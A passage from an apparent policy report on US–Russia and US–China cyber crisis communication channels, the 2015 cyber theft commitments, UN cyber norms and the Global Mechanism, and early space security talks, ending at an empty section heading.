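Trump and Putin discussed a joint cybersecurity unit in July 2017, but Trump dropped the idea within days, after criticism from Congress. In 2018 the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, the official assigned to the American end of the voice line. In September 2020 Putin proposed keeping all three links in continuous and effective operation, which suggests he did not think they were.

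By his own account, Russia had been trying to use official channels. In June 2021 he told reporters that Russia had fully answered Washington's questions about ten incidents but had received no reply to the 45 requests it sent in 2020 or the 35 it had sent so far in 2021, according to a news report archived by CIMPLE. He did not say how Russia had sent the requests, and they may have included ordinary police matters. Later that year the two governments revived the link between their response teams as part of a short round of cyber consultations, so it had evidently lapsed.

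Those consultations ended when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That April, Khramov announced that Washington had closed the communication channel on cybersecurity, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. Sputnik's *Resumption of Russia-US Cybersecurity Cooperation Depends on Washington* (2025) identifies this channel as one the two governments created after their 2021 summit in Geneva, so the announcement does not appear to refer to the 2013 links.

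The status of the 2013 links is therefore uncertain. In December 2025 Khramov said that the White House had stopped working with his council on cyber matters in March 2022, according to TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. He holds the Russian post designated for the voice line, so that line is probably idle. The NRRC link still carries missile launch notices, so a cyber inquiry could reach Moscow today. There is no public evidence that either government has sent one since the invasion, and no way to know whether the other would answer.

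### Did the channel fail?

Critics can cite 2016 as evidence that a channel for clearing up misunderstandings is of little use against a government that is acting deliberately. They are right, but nobody should have expected more of it. Four days after the 2013 announcement, *Call Me, Maybe* (2013), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, noted that the measures did not restrain espionage or the development of cyber weapons, and that confidence-building measures had at best a mixed record in arms control. Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor and former Pentagon official, told the *Washington Post* that the pact was "a useful step" and that no single step would solve the whole problem.

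Supporters can answer that the link served its limited purpose. In 2016, two and a half years after Russia annexed Crimea and with relations at their worst since the Cold War, Washington used it to send Moscow a carefully worded message, received replies and passed on technical data. The exchange did not cause any escalation. Behrens (2024), in *Cyber Transparency and the Restoration of U.S.-Russian Strategic Stability*, goes further, calling the 2013 measures "an incredible example" of how Cold War mechanisms can work in cyberspace and proposing to build a new agreement on them. But he does not discuss the 2016 exchange, the only well-documented use of the channel, and any such plan should give it considerable weight.

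The defense is right about the delivery of messages but much weaker on the channel's main purpose, which was to stop a misread incident from becoming a crisis. The 2016 case does not test whether the link would do that, because Washington did not think the interference was a mistake, and no other case on the public record tests it. An innocent explanation sent over the link might well calm a future crisis, but this is still a hope based on the nuclear experience and has not been demonstrated.

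The more useful criticism is that the two governments required little of each other. New START notices kept the centers busy because the treaty specified when each side had to send one. Neither government used the same link to send a message about a cyber incident in the more than three years before the 2016 election. Officials had to decide each time whether an incident was serious enough to warrant a message, and by default they sent nothing. A missing notice is evidence of a violation under the 1988 launch agreement, but not under the 2013 measures, which do not require either government to ask about an incident or to answer by a particular date.

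## US–China cyber agreements and crisis lines, 2013–2026

American officials' first concern in cyber talks with China was theft, whereas with Russia they mainly wanted to keep a misread incident from becoming a crisis. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published evidence that Unit 61398 of the Chinese army had spent years copying designs, prices and negotiating plans from companies, most of them American. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, reports that China's Foreign Ministry called such accusations irresponsible and unprofessional.

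In April 2013 Secretary of State John Kerry announced a US–China cyber working group, which first met in Washington that July, after Edward Snowden had begun leaking NSA documents. American delegates wanted China to accept a distinction between spying for national security, which every large country does, and stealing trade secrets for companies. The leaks made this argument hard to win because they showed how much the United States itself spied for national security.

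On May 19, 2014, the Justice Department indicted five officers of Unit 61398 for breaking into the networks of American companies and a labor union. According to the indictment, one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building nuclear plants with a Chinese state company. These were the first American charges against foreign government personnel for this kind of hacking. Beijing denied the charges and suspended the ten-month-old working group the same day, saying Washington lacked sincerity. The US–Russian group had stopped meeting that spring over Crimea, so Washington no longer had regular cyber meetings with either rival.

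### The threat of sanctions

The United States could not arrest the five indicted officers while they stayed in China, and none has stood trial. Sanctions could do more damage. On April 1, 2015, President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks, including theft of trade secrets. Under the order, a Chinese company that used a stolen design could lose access to American banks.

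At the end of August, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. President Xi Jinping, who was due in Washington in late September for his first state visit, sent the Communist Party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate. On September 16 Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. He also told business leaders that his government was preparing measures that would strain relations if the two sides did not resolve the matter.

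The threat probably succeeded partly because Beijing could yield with little public embarrassment. Obama was asking Xi to stop something China denied ever doing, so Xi could promise to abstain without conceding anything. At their joint press conference, Xi said that China "strongly opposes" hacking and asked the United States not to politicize the issue, VOA reported. Gorbachev, by contrast, had asked Reagan to give up a program that Reagan was proud of.

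### The commitments of September 2015

The central promise in the White House fact sheet of September 25 was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

That wording did not prohibit most spying, so either side could still break into the other's ministries, armies and weapons makers for security purposes. Earlier that year, the U.S. government had discovered that hackers, probably Chinese, had taken the personnel records of about 21 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. The promise would not have covered this theft, and American officials did not want it to, because their own agencies would have taken similar Chinese records if they could.

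The rule depends on intent, so it has the same weakness as the definitions of a space weapon. Stealing a jet engine design breaks the promise if the design goes to an airliner factory, but not if it goes to the air force. In China, one state company may build both airliners and military aircraft. FireEye faced this problem with stolen navigation technology that could have military or commercial uses, and concluded that outsiders often cannot classify a theft without seeing who uses the data.

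The governments also promised timely responses to requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests. The U.S. attorney general and secretary of homeland security would chair the American side, and an official of ministerial rank would chair the Chinese side. Police and intelligence agencies from both countries would take part. A hotline would handle disputes over particular requests.

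The US–China arrangement of ministerial meetings and a hotline was better designed than the US–Russia channel of 2013, but it depended on the meetings continuing. The ministers met three times between December 2015 and December 2016. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which was held once, in October 2017. There is no public record of either government using the hotline in a serious dispute.

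### Whether the theft stopped

The best public evidence comes from FireEye, which reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It drew on its own investigations and on sensors in its customers' networks. From early 2013 to May 2016 it found 262 compromises, or cases where an intruder entered a network from outside. Of these, 182 were in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

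The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The drop suggested to private security executives and government advisers that China was keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016).

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, which complicates that reading. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit. Beijing may have ordered this drop to avoid embarrassment.

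The count also has limits as a measure of compliance:

- FireEye saw only its own customers and the cases it investigated.
- It counted break-ins of every kind, including those for military spying, which the promise allowed.
- The monthly chart shows active compromises, so it could fall because companies threw out old intruders as well as because fewer new ones got in.
- It contains nothing about how much anyone stole.

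FireEye credited several causes, one of which was military reorganization. Xi was punishing officers who used state resources for private business, which probably included hacking for paying customers, and on December 31, 2015, he put the army's cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force. The anticorruption campaign fits the timing, but most of the decline was over by the time the new force was created. FireEye also credited public exposure, though the count was still above 70 more than a year after Mandiant's report. The indictment fits the dates best, since the decline began within weeks of it. This suggests that the charges had an effect, but the timing alone isn't enough to separate that effect from those of Xi's other changes that year.

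Better concealment could also have lowered FireEye's count, but it probably explains only part of the fall. For concealment to explain all of it, FireEye's chance of noticing an intrusion would have had to drop about fourteenfold in two years. Even if real intrusions had halved, that chance would have had to drop sevenfold. Later evidence suggests that concealment was still important. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency. It said their group had broken into companies that manage other companies' computers and used those connections to reach the clients. Such an intruder looks like the client's own technical support. The department dated the campaign from about 2014, when FireEye's count started to fall.

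The intrusions had not ended by mid-2016. FireEye had seen 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the agreement. One was collecting files on navigation software at an American technology company. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, told FCW that China was not necessarily "packing up and going home" but was recalculating how to use cyber espionage.

By 2018 the U.S. government had concluded that China was breaking its 2015 commitment. The U.S. Trade Representative reported in March that Chinese theft from American networks was continuing, and in November that it appeared to have grown more frequent and sophisticated. American officials said the campaign behind the December charges violated the commitment. China denied it.

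Most likely, the Chinese army cut back its easily detected commercial hacking from 2014, the agreement helped keep such hacking down for a year or two, and civilian operators who were harder to detect then took over much of the work. The threat of sanctions behind the agreement had also weakened. Such a threat restrains a government that expects to avoid sanctions by complying, but in 2018 Washington was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of the theft. Beijing then had less to gain from restraint, although some of the renewed theft came before the tariffs.

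### The military lines

The US and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998. That year the two militaries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. A telephone link between the defense ministries followed in 2008. In November 2014 the ministries agreed on rules of behavior for encounters at sea and on notice of major military activities, and in September 2015 they added annexes on encounters in the air and on crisis communications. According to the White House fact sheet, the next US priority was an arrangement for announcing ballistic missile launches. The two countries still have no such arrangement.

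Washington has tried to use these and other channels in several emergencies.

| Date | What happened | Result of American calls |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington | President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for a week |
| April 2001 | A U.S. surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | Chinese officials did not return the ambassador's calls for hours |
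| October 2020 and January 2021 | American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack | General Mark Milley reached his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, both times and reassured him |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | China canceled three sets of military meetings and reportedly ignored calls from the Pentagon |
| February 2023 | A U.S. fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina | China's defense minister declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin |

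Milley's calls are the strongest evidence that these contacts can work. He was correcting a mistaken fear, and Li had good reason to listen. In the other cases, Beijing was angry about something Washington had done and showed it by refusing to talk.

The balloon case is weaker evidence of danger than accounts often suggest. Austin asked for the call shortly after the shootdown on February 4, so an answer could not have prevented it. Diplomats were also in contact throughout. American officials had confronted the Chinese embassy on February 1, and Beijing had publicly claimed the balloon was a civilian weather craft. But diplomats cannot quickly tell each other what nearby ships and aircraft are about to do, and the two defense ministers would have had no working contact if Chinese forces had reacted to the shootdown.

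### Why Beijing does not pick up

China's Defense Ministry said on February 9, 2023, that it had declined the call because the United States had acted irresponsibly in shooting down the balloon and had not created the "proper atmosphere." American officials usually consider communication most necessary when relations are bad, while Chinese officials tend to think that it depends on good relations and that the side that damaged relations is responsible for repairing them.

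A second objection is that a crisis line makes American patrols near China safer and so encourages more of them. In June 2023 China's defense minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. The objection has some merit, because American forces operate near China's coast far more often than Chinese forces operate near America's. But China also benefits from avoiding accidents, since the 2001 collision killed the Chinese pilot and a war that began by accident would be fought mostly around China.

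The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and China cited the sanctions when it refused a meeting between him and Austin in Singapore.

Beijing also ties military contacts to other disputes, and has repeatedly suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan, including in 2010. This may be the most durable obstacle, since suspending contacts is useful to China as a punishment only if Washington values them more than Beijing does.

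Outside analysts add that officers in China's army have little authority to speak for the party leadership, so an officer who answers in the first hours of a crisis may not be allowed to say anything. Chinese officials don't give this reason.

### Rebuilding the contacts, 2023–2026

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to restore military contacts when they met in California in November 2023. The maritime safety talks resumed in April 2024 (Baldor, 2024, *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea*). That November, China's new defense minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin in Laos, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described the refusal as the first such breakdown in a year.

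After Donald Trump returned to office, a trade war slowed the contacts again, and the militaries were still gradually restoring them in November 2025, according to Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. The two defense ministries had already had a telephone link for seventeen years when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that month that he and Dong had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels to deconflict and de-escalate any problems", according to The Watch, an American military magazine.

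When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The leaders also agreed to set up the AI incident channel.

On November 2 and 3, officers and officials met in Washington in a working group on the same subject. They discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, and China's Defense Ministry counted it as the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The first such group met by video in October 2020, in the same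 week as Milley's first call. If the count starts there, the group has met in about half of the years since it began.

The memorandum was still unfinished in mid-November. The Russian magazine *Profil* cited a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the negotiations. The older contacts continued, and naval officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20. They reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air and set an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

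Regular meetings of this kind may help the two sides avoid misreading each other's moves, a problem that a telephone line cannot solve. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026) describes a private crisis simulation in which the American team made moves it meant as restraint and the Chinese team read them as preparations for combat. This was only a simulation, but officers could find and discuss such misreadings before a real crisis.

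## The UN cyber expert groups and the permanent body that followed, 2004–2026

The United States, Russia and China have also discussed cyber operations at the UN for more than twenty years. Six expert groups met between 2004 and 2021. Two working groups open to every member state met between 2019 and 2025, and a permanent body replaced them in 2026. These discussions continued through the disputes over Crimea, Ukraine and Taiwan that stopped many of the bilateral talks. Their main product is eleven voluntary norms. The whole General Assembly has endorsed the norms, but they have done little to prevent the most serious attacks.

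### Six expert groups and four reports

| Years | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 15 | No report |
| 2009–10 | 15 | Call for further talks and confidence-building measures |
| 2012–13 | 15 | Agreement that international law applies |
| 2014–15 | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–17 | 25 | No report |
| 2019–21 | 25 | Guidance on the norms and a first mention of the law of war by name |

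The first group failed under a Russian chairman. Its members disagreed about whether to discuss the content that networks carry or only the networks themselves, and about whether existing law was enough to govern military uses of computers. That autumn the United States cast the only vote against Russia's yearly resolution on information security, and did the same in each of the next three years.

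The Obama administration dropped this opposition in 2009, and the second group produced a short report the following year. In June 2013, the same month Obama and Putin announced their own cyber measures, the third group's experts agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. The Charter bans the use of force between states, so a cyberattack that amounts to force is illegal without any new treaty. The experts also agreed that the principles of state sovereignty apply, which Russia and China could cite to support government control over networks. They did not settle how the law applies, for example how much damage an intrusion must do to count as force.

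### The norms that matter in a crisis

In 2015 the fourth group recommended eleven norms. The United States won the ones it most wanted, on critical infrastructure and emergency response teams, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. Five of the eleven bear directly on a crisis:

- A state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or impairs its service to the public.
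- It should respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb such attacks coming from its own territory.
- It should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts.
- It should not harm another state's emergency response teams or use its own teams for attacks.
- After an incident, it should consider all relevant information, including the wider context and the difficulty of tracing the attacker.

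The other six cover general cooperation, crime, human rights, protecting a state's own infrastructure, supply chain security, and reporting software flaws.

The infrastructure norm, as reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), does not mention peacetime, although American officials had promoted it as a peacetime rule and people still often describe it that way. Its scope is limited instead by its reference to international law. A state that shuts down a foreign power station in peacetime will normally break that law, but in war an army may lawfully attack a power station that contributes to the enemy's military effort, as long as the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The norm therefore forbids little that was legal before. It is useful because it names a class of targets that all governments have accepted as sensitive, though each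 government decides for itself which infrastructure is critical.

The norm on response teams adds more, because these teams exchange technical data that might reveal who attacked whom. Disabling them in a crisis would make mistaken retaliation more likely.

### The collapse of 2017

The General Assembly asked the fifth group to keep studying how international law applies to information technology, according to the United Nations. The group's talks broke down in June 2017 over a draft paragraph on the right of self-defense, the law of war, and countermeasures. Countermeasures are otherwise illegal steps a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law.

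The American expert, Michele Markoff, said governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without limits. The Cuban expert, Miguel Rodríguez, said the paragraph would turn cyberspace into a theater of military operations and justify punishment, even by force, whenever a state claimed to be a victim. Russian officials made similar arguments.

Cuba's objection was weak when applied to the law of war, which restricts armies once they are fighting but doesn't authorize them to start. It was stronger when applied to self-defense and countermeasures, which allow a state to retaliate against whoever it believes attacked it. In 2017 few governments could check an American or Russian claim about the source of an intrusion, so a small country could reasonably fear that a powerful one would blame the wrong party.

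### Two rival forums

In late 2018 Russia and the United States put competing resolutions to the General Assembly. Russia's resolution created a working group open to every member state and included its own list of rules, which Western governments saw as an attempt to rewrite the 2015 norms. The American resolution created a sixth expert group, whose mandate, according to the United Nations, was to build on the earlier reports.

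Both resolutions passed, the Russian one by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12. The UN has 193 member states, so at least 64 must have voted for both. Many governments evidently cared more about having talks than about which great power ran them.

Both forums reached consensus in 2021, the working group in March and the expert group in May. It probably helped that each sponsor wanted its own forum to succeed and could expect retaliation if it wrecked the other's. The working group's Swiss chairman probably also helped by putting contested proposals, including those for new binding obligations, in a separate summary that nobody had to accept.

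The expert group settled part of the 2017 dispute and left the rest open. The 2015 group had listed the main principles of the law of war, such as proportionality, without naming that body of law. Its successor named it and added that it applies only during armed conflict, that recalling it does not legitimize conflict, and that governments should study further how and when its principles apply.

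### What the second working group produced

Russia had already won approval in December 2020 for a second open working group, to run from 2021 to 2025. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine about two months after the group's first substantive session, but the members still agreed on a report every year from 2022 on. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, writes in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that the chairman, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, deserves credit for this. Gafoor had the group adopt yearly progress reports that built on one another, Meyer explains, so the final one contained much that governments had already accepted.

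The group adopted its final report on July 11, 2025. It had agreed on a directory of contact points, a website to match countries that need training with those that offer it, and the design of a permanent body. It had not added any norms or finished a checklist for carrying out the existing ones. According to Digital Watch, an online observatory of internet policy, many governments complained that references to the law of war had disappeared from the final text while minority proposals for a treaty remained. Russia thought the report gave too much space to implementing old norms and too little to writing new ones.

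The directory is the group's most practical product. Each participating government names a diplomat and a technical expert whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. It opened in May 2024 with a standard message template and periodic tests of whether contacts respond. In March 2025 Gafoor held four days of simulated incidents so officials could practice both roles.

A country that finds an attack coming from a state with which it has few diplomatic ties can now look up whom to ask in the directory. This helps small countries most. The United States and Russia already had a staffed link, while the directory only lists contacts. Like their 2013 measures, it does not oblige any government to ask about an incident or to answer. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes making the directory a working tool for crises as a realistic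 goal for the next few years, which implies that it isn't one yet.

### The Global Mechanism

The General Assembly approved the permanent body, usually called the Global Mechanism, in resolution 80/16. It works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, delegates hold a week of plenary meetings and a week of meetings in two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on building the skills and institutions that poorer countries lack. In the fifth year, a review conference can change how the body works, but the body does not need to be renewed to continue.

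The permanent body should save effort, because delegates to the temporary groups spent much of their time arguing about what would come next. But EU Cyber Direct points out that the end of a mandate also forced governments to compromise, and the new body has no such deadline.

The permanent body makes decisions by consensus, the rule that deadlocked the Conference on Disarmament. At their first meeting, in New York on March 30 and 31, 2026, delegates elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as chair for two years, after Russia had challenged how the UN secretariat handled her nomination. They could not agree on an agenda for the July plenary or on who would choose the leaders of the thematic groups.

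The agenda dispute concerned a single item. López had listed the subjects neutrally, including "international law". Iran and Russia wanted wording from an earlier report that also mentioned gaps in the law and possible binding obligations, according to Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026). The European Union and Canada replied that singling out one paragraph of an agreed text would reopen the whole agreement, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

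On July 20 delegates adopted a compromise agenda for both 2026 and 2027. The disputed item now refers "in particular" to the paragraph Iran and Russia had wanted, without repeating its contents. Russia can use the reference to raise its treaty, and European governments can say they conceded no new language.

On June 29 López announced that she was appointing four group leaders, from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands, without waiting for consensus. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records the protest that followed. Nicaragua, speaking also for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Burkina Faso, rejected the procedure and said it would set no precedent. Russia called the decision illegitimate.

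Iran had the best legal argument. An early draft of the body's rules let the chair appoint these leaders, but negotiators removed that provision because some governments objected. Supporters of López answered that General Assembly chairs normally make such appointments. The deletion suggests that governments never agreed to give her this power, but they never agreed on another method either. If she had waited for agreement, any one government could have kept the groups from starting. The objectors dissociated themselves from the procedure but did not walk out, so the groups could go ahead.

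At the July plenary, governments also disagreed about admitting outside experts. Of the 92 companies, universities and other organizations that applied to attend, governments blocked 50, with Russia objecting to 43 of them. Any government can block an applicant without giving a reason. Russia said generally that these organizations engage in "unfounded political attribution" of cyberattacks or spread propaganda. The EU blocked Positive Technologies, a Russian security company under EU sanctions, and published its reasons. The United States said it had not objected to any applicant.

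The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from December 7 to 11, 2026. In July many governments wanted them to begin with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, and the protection of critical infrastructure. According to the United Nations, China argued that the chair should not choose topics by counting supporters, because that would turn consensus into a kind of vote. Canada and Britain say the 50 blocked organizations may attend because the group meetings are informal, while China, Iran and Russia want the plenary's rules to apply.

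### Russia's case for a treaty

Much of this procedural fighting comes from an older disagreement over whether rules should be binding or voluntary. Russia has wanted binding rules since it first raised the subject, and PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia’s National Interests* calls this disagreement a cause of the expert groups' most heated arguments. Russia now promotes a UN convention on international information security. NAIIS, a Russian association that attends the UN talks and supports the convention, argues that binding obligations could protect supply chains and limit the spread of malicious software and hardware.

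Russia mainly argues that technology has created problems older law does not cover. Western governments reply that existing law is sufficient and that states should carry out what they have already agreed before negotiating more.

The Western position is weaker than it sounds. Governments agreed in 2013 that international law applies, but in 2025 they were still deferring the question of how. If nobody can confidently apply the law to a particular intrusion, there is something like a gap. But a treaty would fill it only if governments settled the disagreements that have kept the question open, and they could record that settlement just as well in a voluntary text. A ban on possessing cyber tools would also be as hard to verify as it was when Russia first suggested one, because the tools are ambiguous.

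At the July plenary, France said that those promoting an alternative treaty were also the first to violate the UN Charter. The remark gives reason to doubt that binding rules would change behavior, although it does not rebut Russia's legal argument. The Charter is about as binding as any international law, and Russia invaded Ukraine despite it.

### Did the norms change conduct?

Western governments have blamed Russia for three attacks that are often cited as breaches of the norms. Russia denies responsibility for all of them.

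| Attack | What happened | Formal blame |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | Intruders opened circuit breakers by remote control and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours | EU sanctions in July 2020, U.S. charges in October 2020 |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destructive code spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then around the world | British and American statements in February 2018 |
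| Viasat, February 2022 | Attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, about an hour before Russia's invasion | EU, British and American statements in May 2022 |

The attack on the grid is the clearest breach. It took place on December 23, 2015, the same day the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all states to be guided by the new norms. Russia could hardly have defended it as a lawful act of war, because at the time it denied being a party to the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

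NotPetya struck four days after the 2017 expert group broke up. It disabled hospitals, shipping terminals and government offices. It spread through a software update, the kind of attack the norm on supply chains was meant to prevent.

Viasat is a harder case. Ukraine's army used the network, so it was probably a legitimate military target once the war began. The infrastructure norm covers only acts that break international law. The attack also cut off civilian users in several countries and severed the remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Whether these effects made the attack unlawful depends on how much civilian harm the attackers should have expected and how lawyers weigh the loss of an internet connection. The invasion was illegal, but that does not make every target in it unlawful.

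These cases are good evidence that the norms did not restrain Russia when it badly wanted to do damage, but they are weak evidence about other states, because an attack that a government decides against leaves no public trace. Meyer writes that states have often honored the norms "in the breach", citing the widespread planting of malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. His example is better evidence of a gap in the infrastructure norm than of governments breaking it, because the norm does not forbid planting code that has yet to do any damage.

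According to the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross told the July plenary that cyber operations in recent conflicts had cut power and disrupted water supplies, transport and banking.

Defenders of the norms reply that the norms are partly meant to let governments hold an attacker to a standard it has accepted. Some evidence supports this. When the EU condemned the Viasat attack, it called Russia's conduct contrary to expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. On July 13, 2026, EU governments and their allies jointly condemned another set of Russian operations. Later that month, according to the United Nations, Ukraine told the plenary that such statements and the accompanying sanctions express a joint protest.

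Western governments have also become faster at formally assigning blame, taking more than four years for the grid attack, about eight months for NotPetya and eleven weeks for Viasat. The norms probably explain only a small part of this change. Intelligence agencies and private security companies got better at tracing attacks, and Western governments were already united against Russia in the spring of 2022. They could have condemned all three attacks without the norms, but the norms gave them common wording that Russia had helped to write.

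The same 2015 report also gives accused states a defense. It says that an attack's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute the attack to that state, and that accusations should be substantiated. Russia can therefore call each condemnation unproven, and its accusers are often reluctant to publish the intelligence that would prove their case. Most of the governments that sign these statements are also American allies, which makes the statements easier for Russia to dismiss than a protest by Brazil, India and South Africa would be.

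Still, Moscow takes public attribution seriously. It cited attribution as a reason for excluding organizations from the plenary, and the experts it kept out include some of those best able to supply evidence of who carried out an attack. The norms have probably made attacks somewhat more damaging to the attacking government's reputation, but there is no good evidence that the prospect of such damage has ever prevented a major attack.

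### What the move to the UN gained and lost

The UN talks have lasted longer than any bilateral cyber arrangement between the great powers. The US–Russian working group met once, and the consultations of 2021 ended within months. At the UN, Russian and American delegates approved common texts in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, while Russia was at war in Ukraine and the United States was arming Ukrainian forces. The texts were easy to accept because they were not binding, but they kept an agreed vocabulary in use, and the talks gave officials who deal with cyber incidents a reason to keep meeting. Small countries, which had no part in the hotlines, gained a say in the talks and a list of people to contact.

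The drawback was that the discussion moved away from nuclear weapons. In their 2025 report, governments devoted sixteen paragraphs to existing and potential threats. They mentioned ransomware, undersea cables, satellite communications, elections, humanitarian organizations and stolen cryptocurrency, but not nuclear weapons or the warning and command systems that control them.

The infrastructure norm does not close this gap. Each government decides what counts as its critical infrastructure, so it could include its nuclear command network. But part of the norm protects services to the public, which a command network does not provide, and the rest does not cover an intruder who enters the network and waits without damaging it.

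Obama and Putin had already assigned cyber operations and strategic stability to different talks in 2013, so the UN did not cause this separation by itself. The UN is also not a good place to bring the two subjects back together. Any government may raise nuclear command systems under the Global Mechanism's agenda item on threats, but it would do so in front of 192 other delegations, nearly all from countries without nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power will describe the weak points of its own command network to them. The expert groups were somewhat better suited to the subject because they met in private and always included the five permanent members of the Security Council, but the last of them finished its work in 2021.

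## Space and cyber in stability talks with Russia and China, 2017–2026

A nuclear power is more likely to discuss the weak points of command networks in private, with one rival at a time, than at the UN. American and Russian officials had several chances to do so between 2017 and 2022, when they raised space and cyber operations both at their nuclear talks and at separate meetings held alongside them. They never agreed on which format to use. Russia wanted a single negotiation on everything that could affect the outcome of a nuclear war, while the United States preferred to take the subjects separately.

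Thomas Shannon, a U.S. undersecretary of state, and Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, opened the talks in Helsinki on September 12, 2017. According to *U.S., Russian Strategic Stability Talks Begin* (Reif, 2017), they agreed to keep observing New START but did not disclose their agenda. Delegations met again in Geneva in July 2019 and in Vienna in January 2020. In Vienna they discussed nuclear stockpiles, crisis and arms race stability, and whether to bring in other countries, according to the State Department (2020). They also agreed that experts would meet on particular topics, starting with space.

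### The space exchange of July 2020

US and Russian experts met in Vienna on July 27, 2020, for their countries' first formal talks on space security since 2013. An official from the State Department's arms control bureau led the American side, which included the head of the Space Force's operations command. The Russians planned to send diplomats, Defense Ministry officials and staff from the space agency, Roscosmos. The talks reportedly lasted 13 hours.

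In the State Department's *Briefing With Assistant Secretary for International Security and Nonproliferation* (2020), Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary who had led the American side in January, said he wanted governments to affirm that the law of war applies in space, as he said they had done for cyberspace. He also wanted a communication line between the two countries' satellite operators, so that they could talk when one satellite came too close to another. A reporter objected that the cyber rules were not well established, and a UN expert group had indeed collapsed in 2017, partly over the law of war.

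Twelve days earlier, a Russian satellite, Cosmos 2543, had come unusually close to an American government satellite, then moved near another Russian one and released an object. The United States called this a weapon test, while Russia said the satellite was inspecting a nearby satellite. A call on an operators' line might have explained the approach, but it could not have settled whether the object was a weapon.

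After the meeting, the State Department said only that Russia and the United States had exchanged views and discussed a "forward-looking agenda". The two sides held a closed videoconference on space in March 2021, according to Interfax's *Deputy Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov* (2021). There is no public record of an agreed text or an operators' line. Ryabkov complained that the Americans would talk only about debris, while Moscow wanted to work from the PPWT, the Russian-Chinese draft treaty. Ford had already dismissed that approach because he thought nobody could adequately define a space weapon or verify a ban on one.

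The two governments also described the Vienna meeting differently. Ford presented it as a separate dialogue, like the one Washington had held three times with Beijing. Asked what the meetings with Beijing had achieved, he said only that the most recent was in the summer of 2019. The Russian Foreign Ministry listed space as one of three working groups in a single strategic dialogue, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. The other two groups, on nuclear doctrine and on verification, met over the next three days.

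### One equation or several tracks

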